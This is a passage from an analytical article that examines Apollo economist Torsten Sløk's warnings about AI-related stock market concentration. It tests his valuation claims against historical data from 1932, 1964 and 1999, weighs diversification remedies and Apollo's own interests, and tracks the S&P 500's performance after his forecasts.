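In *Apollo's Chief Economist Proposes a New 60/40 Strategy for Investing*, Lapshin, relying on a Business Insider article, credits Sløk with advising investors to put 60% in AI-related assets and 40% in assets that do not depend on AI. In his quoted remarks, Sløk gives no such split and only urges investors to consider what happens if AI does better or worse than expected. His 3 August note recommends no percentages either.

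The "new 60/40" makes more sense as a way to classify a portfolio's holdings than as a target. By Bianco's count, AI-related companies make up 49% of the S&P 500, so someone with 60% in the index and 40% in bonds has about 29% in AI shares. Raising that share to 60% would roughly double their exposure to AI, which would defeat the purpose of the split.

An equal-weight fund cuts the top ten companies from 40% of the portfolio to 2%, and Bianco's 41 AI-related companies from 49% to about 8%. Compared with the market, that is a big bet against AI, which would have been expensive in recent years. Regular rebalancing also adds trading costs.

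**Value shares and stock pickers.** Sløk has argued for value shares, which are cheap relative to profits or assets. Holding them reduces a portfolio's weight in expensive AI companies, although a cheap chipmaker can still qualify as a value share. Hiring a manager to choose the shares is harder to defend, because von Moltke and Sløk report that about 90% of active managers fell short of their benchmark over ten years.

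**Foreign shares.** Most other national markets are more concentrated than the American one, as Carlson points out, but this matters less to someone who invests in many of them. A fund spread evenly over ten countries, each with half its market in ten companies, would have an average of only 0.5% in each of those companies. Actual global funds are less balanced because they hold so many American shares. According to Dallas, the ten largest American companies make up about 25% of a widely used world index, compared with 40% of the S&P 500. Adding South Korea would bring in more AI-linked companies, since its two largest are the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

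In November, Sløk compared the roughly 6% yield on high-grade corporate bonds with the S&P 500's forward earnings yield of 4.5%, which is expected profit as a percentage of the share price. He concluded that investors "are now paid more" to own the bonds. The two yields aren't comparable, because profits can grow while a bond's interest payments are usually fixed. He is right that the bonds are much less volatile.

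AI companies' share of the bond market is growing too. The hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade bond index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026, and Sløk expects it to approach 10% by 2030. In the first part of 2026, AI-related borrowers issued a net $140 billion of investment-grade bonds, and all other borrowers issued a net $146 billion. But 4.8% is about a tenth of AI's share of the stock index, so these bonds still offer real diversification.

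**Private assets.** In the same August note, Sløk recommended European private credit, sports-related financing and hybrid credit, which combines features of loans and shares. He wrote that different economic forces drive their returns, but gave no correlations. He later reported that private equity deals in sports had doubled to almost 200 a year, which shows that they are popular but not whether they hold up when AI shares fall. Even low correlations could mislead, because managers estimate the value of private holdings only occasionally, so reported values can stay steady while a market fall hurts the underlying businesses.

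### Apollo's interest

The August note recommends credit, hybrid investments and sports, and Apollo advertises businesses in all three. The company also has a stake in the AI boom because it finances data centres. At Sintra, Sløk spoke favourably of private data-centre loans. He said many are guaranteed by hyperscalers or chipmakers and secured by land and chips, so they carry the same risk as those companies' bonds but with extra protection.

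By that account, the loans are another bet on AI. A slump in AI would also cut the resale value of the chips used as collateral, just when lenders needed it most. Sløk described the collateral as having a long useful life, while Dallas's calculation writes off the hyperscalers' equipment over five years. Sløk also told the audience that demand for AI computing was unlikely to reach a limit like those that ended earlier building booms. Apollo can profit both from investors who fear AI and from companies that borrow to build it.

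Firms with other interests also warn about concentration. Capital Group's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk* makes much the same case, though Capital Group sells actively managed funds and would also gain if savers left the index. Vanguard's view is a better check on these warnings, because index funds are its main business. According to Moneywise, it has suggested a portfolio of 40% shares and 60% bonds, with the shares tilted towards value, smaller companies and foreign markets.

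Apollo's financial interest matters more for the choice of remedy than for the warning. Vanguard's suggestions are all available through cheap public funds, without the higher fees and long lock-ups of private credit. An investor could also halve their exposure to the largest companies by moving half of an S&P 500 fund into three-month Treasury bills, which yield around 4% according to Sløk's November figures.

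## How does it compare with earlier periods, and what came after?

The S&P 500 is about as concentrated today as it was in 1964, and much more concentrated than in 2000. Sløk's claim that the largest companies are also more overvalued than in the dot-com years depends on how he averages their valuations. The index has risen more than 40% since he first made that claim, although most of the Magnificent Seven have trailed it in 2026.

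### The late 1990s

Sløk wrote in Apollo's *AI Bubble Today Is Bigger Than the IT Bubble in the 1990s* in July 2025 that the ten largest companies were "more overvalued than they were in the 1990s". He had made nearly the same claim in February 2024, but Hetzner quoted him then as comparing them with the tech bubble "in the mid-1990s". That is an easier test, because share prices rose most steeply at the end of the decade.

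His evidence is a single chart of forward P/Es since 1990, showing the top ten companies, the other companies and the whole index. In the version that Sløk and colleagues published in January 2026, the top-ten line is labelled as a median, the midpoint of the ten companies' P/Es. A median doesn't reflect how expensive the most expensive companies are, and in 1999 a few were extremely expensive. *Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) gives forward P/Es of 65 for Microsoft, 42 for General Electric and 97 for Cisco, the three largest American companies at the end of that year, but Sløk's median would have been the same if Cisco's P/E had been 45.

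At the end of 2023 the three largest companies were Apple at 29 times earnings, Microsoft at 31 and Alphabet at 21. In *Market Concentration* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), David Kostin, then Goldman Sachs's chief US equity strategist, put the leading technology companies at about 31 times earnings in November 2024, against 47 for the internet companies at the centre of the dot-com boom. So the typical top-ten company may well have been more expensive relative to earnings in 2025 than in 2000, but the leading technology companies were cheaper than their dot-com counterparts. Most people who hear that this bubble is bigger are probably thinking of those leading companies.

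In April 2026, Slok (2026) reported that the technology sector's forward P/E had fallen from 40 to 20. Technology shares had not lost half their value, so most of the drop must have come from higher profit forecasts. The starting figure of 40 is hard to reconcile with his own January chart book, where the line for technology, media and telecom companies stays below 28. If the figure of 20 is right and the forecast profits arrive, much of the overvaluation he described in July 2025 had disappeared nine months later.

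The January chart book also has a slide on trailing P/Es, whose title gives the top ten's average as "around 50", but the ten P/Es have an average of 68.6 and a median of 36. One is 346.0, the next highest is 63.7, and the other eight lie between 22.0 and 45.8. The 346.0 is almost certainly Tesla, which traded at more than 300 times its past year's earnings at the time. Without it, the average is 38, which doesn't match the title either.

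The most useful figure is the P/E of an equal investment in each of the ten companies. Someone who put $100 into each would have bought about $26.50 of yearly profit for $1,000, a P/E of 38. That is expensive, but far below 68.6. Tesla would have supplied only 29 cents of the profit.

### The largest company then and now

The same book's ranking of each year's largest company also gives its P/E.

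| Company and year | Rank by weight | P/E |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2023 | 1st | 31 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 2nd | 46 |
| IBM, 1984 | 7th | 11 |
| Microsoft, 1999 | 16th | 62 |

Microsoft had a smaller weight than today's leaders but a much higher price relative to its profits. Its shareholders lost an average of 1.0% a year from the start of 2000 to the end of 2013, dividends included, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. Cisco's shareholders lost 5.6% a year, or more than half their money in total. But a low P/E doesn't protect investors from a fall in profits. IBM looked cheap in 1984, and its shares still lost about half their value by the end of 1993 as personal computers undermined its main business.

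The ranking starts in 1981, so it leaves out AT&T, which had the largest weight of all. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management whom Nathan and Grimberg also interviewed, noted that the company made up 13% of the American market in 1960. In the chart book, Nvidia's weight is below 8%.

Mauboussin and Callahan found that the largest company in the S&P 500 trailed the index by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year from 1950 to 2023. But from 2014 to 2023 it beat the index by 15.9 points a year, so anyone who avoided the largest company because of its earlier record would have missed most of the gains from Apple and Microsoft.

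### Who pays for the boom

At Sintra in June 2026, Sløk gave central bankers a more reassuring comparison with the 1990s. He said the stock market and short-term bank loans, both of which are fragile in a downturn, largely financed the technology bubble. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds now provide much more of the money. In his example, a pension fund with obligations 20 years away is a better owner for a 20-year data centre than a bank whose depositors can withdraw overnight.

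This arrangement reduces the risk of a run, in which lenders all want their money back at once, but it doesn't make a bad investment good. Telecom companies also sold long-term bonds in the 1990s, and WorldCom owed tens of billions of dollars on them when it went bankrupt in 2002.

The hyperscalers are also investing a much bigger share of GDP than telecom companies did in the dot-com years, according to the January chart book. They have been able to pay for most of it from their own cash flow, but capital spending rose from about 60% of their operating cash flow in September 2025 to about 80% by March 2026, according to Slok, Shah and Galwankar (2026), in *Monitoring the AI Trade*.

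Sløk told the Sintra audience to expect a "gradual and broadly positive transition", and thought any correction might be more orderly than earlier technology slumps. Five months before, he had published the slide about a bubble bigger than the one in the 1990s. Readers of the Daily Spark would have come away far more worried than the central bankers at Sintra, although the two positions are compatible if shares are overpriced but the loans are sound.

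He also compared the scale of construction to that of the nineteenth-century railways. That precedent is less comforting than he made it sound. The railways were very useful, but by the mid-1890s about a quarter of American track belonged to bankrupt companies, and both shareholders and bondholders lost money.

### Before 1990

Sløk's series on the top-ten share starts in 1990, when the share was near its lowest point of the past century, which makes the rise look more exceptional than it is. Capital Group's *4 charts that expose market concentration risks* has data from 1964, when the ten largest companies made up 39% of the S&P 500. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026) uses data going back to the 1920s from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). Zawya published an update of Mauboussin and Callahan's series.

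| Date | Top-ten share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1932 | 37.3% | All US stocks | Morningstar |
| 1963 | 30% | All US stocks | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 1964 | 39% | S&P 500 | Capital Group |
| 2000 | About 25% | S&P 500 | Nathan and Grimberg |
| September 2025 | 33.8% | All US stocks | Zawya |
| October 2025 | 37.7% | All US stocks | Morningstar |

The figures for 1963 and 1964 are consistent because the S&P 500 covers about 80% of the American market by value, so 30% of all stocks is about 37.5% of the index. The gap between September and October 2025 is too large for one month's trading and probably reflects different ways of counting, so it is safer to compare dates within one series. On that basis, concentration has passed its 1932 and 1963 peaks. Today's share of about 40% is only a percentage point or so higher than in 1964.

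The largest companies were more varied in 1964. They included AT&T, General Motors, ExxonMobil, IBM and Texaco, so they depended on telephones, cars, oil and computers.

In October 2026, Bianco compared AI with past booms using a chart of earlier peaks by Bank of America's Michael Hartnett. He replaced the chart's current figure with 49%, the combined share of the 41 companies he counts as AI-related. That share exceeds every episode on the chart except the railways.

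The comparison exaggerates how extreme the present is, because Bianco widened the definition only for today. His 41 companies will always add up to more than the ten largest of them, and they include utilities that sell power to data centres. A matching figure for the railways would include the steelmakers and coal mines that supplied them, and one for 1999 would include the makers of fibre-optic cable.

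*从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that Bank of America's "AI Big 10" (the Magnificent Seven plus Broadcom, AMD and Micron) reached 48% of the S&P 500 in June. Sløk put the ten largest companies at a little over 40% that month. No ten companies can outweigh the ten largest, so the two figures must use different measures of market value.

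### What followed earlier peaks

Mauboussin and Callahan divided the years since 1950 into periods of rising and falling concentration and calculated the S&P 500's yearly return, including dividends, in each.

| Period | Concentration | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1963 | Rising | 16.4% |
| 1964–1993 | Falling | 10.5% |
| 1994–1999 | Rising | 23.5% |
| 2000–2013 | Falling | 3.6% |
| 2014–2023 | Rising | 12.0% |

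The average return for the whole period was 11.4%, so returns were above average whenever concentration was rising and below average whenever it was falling. But the two declines were very different. Concentration fell for thirty years after its peak in the early 1960s, and investors earned almost the average return. A dollar invested at the start of that decline grew to about $20 before inflation.

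Those thirty years did include a severe crash. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many investors thought the Nifty Fifty, a group of large, fashionable growth companies, were worth buying at any price. The S&P 500 then fell 48% between January 1973 and October 1974. It returned 5.9% a year over the 1970s, less than inflation, and 17.5% a year over the 1980s. After March 2000 the index fell 49% in two and a half years, and it lost 0.9% a year over the 2000s, including dividends.

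An investor can't use this history to decide when to sell, because the returns in the table came while concentration was rising or falling, not afterward, and nobody knew when a period had ended until years later. The link between concentration and returns is also partly mechanical, because when the largest companies' stock prices soar, both the index and those companies' weight in it rise.

Concentration can even peak after a crash. Morningstar points out that this happened after 1929, and that the market also stayed top-heavy for a couple of years after the bubble burst in 2000. Someone who sold when concentration peaked in May 1932 would have done so only weeks before the market hit bottom. The top-ten share passed its dot-com level in late 2020, and the S&P 500 has almost doubled since.

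### Goldman's low-return forecast

Goldman Sachs tried to turn concentration into a more precise forecast. *The S&P 500's decade of eye-popping returns is over* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that on 18 October 2024 the bank's analysts predicted that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year over the next decade, with minus 1% at the low end. Kostin told Nathan and Grimberg that the same model without concentration predicted 7%. Over ten years, $1,000 grows to $1,344 at 3% and to $1,967 at 7%.

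Kostin gave two reasons for the effect. A portfolio that depends on a few companies is more volatile, and the companies' high prices don't compensate investors for that. Investors were also pricing in long-run growth of about 20% a year, and only around 3% of S&P 500 companies have increased their sales that fast for ten years in a row. He saw no relationship between concentration and returns over a year or less.

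Lamont called the worries about concentration "totally overblown". He agreed that large growth companies looked overpriced, but argued that expensive shares do badly whether or not they dominate the index. He cited the 1984 break-up of AT&T into seven regional companies, which reduced concentration overnight but did not make the market safer.

There is too little data to settle this very well. Kostin's model used about 100 years of history, which contains only ten separate decades and a handful of concentration peaks. He acknowledged that the model had been too pessimistic in past periods of rapid technological change. Goldman's later ten-year forecast was about 6.5% a year, according to Allmind's *A Dark Prediction from Wall Street*.

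Ro (2024), in *Experts push back on Goldman Sachs' forecast for low returns*, recorded the S&P 500 at 5,808 a week after Goldman's original forecast of 3% annual returns. The index has since gained about 11% a year before dividends, so it would have to return only about 0.5% a year until October 2034 for the forecast to come true. Returns have been that low before, in the decade after 2000.

### The market since his warnings

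The index closed at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, according to Der Stieg (2026), in *Beneath the Index*.

| Sløk's warning | Index at the time | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024: top ten more overvalued than in the tech bubble | 5,089 | +43% |
| End of June 2024: record gap between value and earnings | 5,460 | +34% |
| July 2025: AI bubble bigger than the 1990s bubble | 6,264 | +16% |

Including dividends, the index has returned roughly 38% since the end of June 2024 and 18% since July 2025. An investor who moved half of a $10,000 index fund into Treasury bills in June 2024 would now have about $12,400, compared with $13,800 for one who did nothing. The first investor would have given up about $1,400 for protection against a fall that has not happened.

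It doesn't prove the warnings wrong. Most of them describe a vulnerability: if AI disappoints, index funds will lose more than their owners expect. Such a vulnerability can last for years without causing losses. The press sometimes presented it as a prediction, as when Fortune (2025) described Sløk as warning that AI hype "risks crashing the market" worse than in the dot-com bust. His one-sentence note of July 2025 doesn't mention a crash.

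Sløk has also made forecasts that can be tested. In October 2024, he wrote in Apollo's *Low Returns Expected in the S&P 500 Over the Coming Years* that a forward P/E of almost 22 implied a return of 3% a year for three years. For that to be right, the index would have to fall about 13% from its current level by October 2027, and further if his figure includes dividends. The forecast was weak from the start. Apollo's *Forward P/E ratio 21.8 implies 2.9% 3-year subsequent annualized return* (2024) plots the data behind it, in which the P/E accounts for only 22% of the variation in three-year returns.

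In December 2025, Sløk went further and told investors to expect a return of zero over the coming decade, in Apollo's *Expected Returns in Public Equities Over the Coming Years*. The link between the P/E and later returns is much stronger over ten years, with the P/E accounting for 73% of the variation in Apollo's *S&P 500 forward P/E ratio vs subsequent 10-year annualized returns* (2025). But if the data start in 1990, as in his other P/E charts, they cover fewer than four separate decades, and nearly all the evidence on what follows a P/E above 20 comes from the dot-com bust. Neither of his forecasts uses concentration.

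Sløk looks better for asking investors in July 2025 whether the Magnificent Seven would be the best AI investments of the next five to ten years. 樊 reported on 1 December that, of the seven, only Alphabet and Apple had beaten the S&P 500 in 2026. A fund that holds the index without the seven was already ahead of it by mid-August, according to *XMAG Is Outperforming the S&P 500 in 2026* (Beren, 2026).

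The seven companies' profits grew 27.0% in the third quarter, while those of the S&P 493 grew 34.7%. It was the first time since 2022 that the seven had grown more slowly. This undercuts Sløk's 2025 argument that flat forecasts for the S&P 493 meant a bleak outlook for everyone else. But the 493 include chipmakers such as Micron and Broadcom, so their faster growth doesn't show that the index depends less on AI. Sløk and colleagues calculated that semiconductor companies alone made up 18% of the S&P 500 in July.

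AI shares and the rest of the market have also stopped moving together. Bianco found that the six-month correlation between his 41 companies and the others had turned slightly negative by October. While that lasts, gains elsewhere can offset losses in AI, and the index has fallen only about 6% since mid-August. In 2008, shares in almost every industry fell together.
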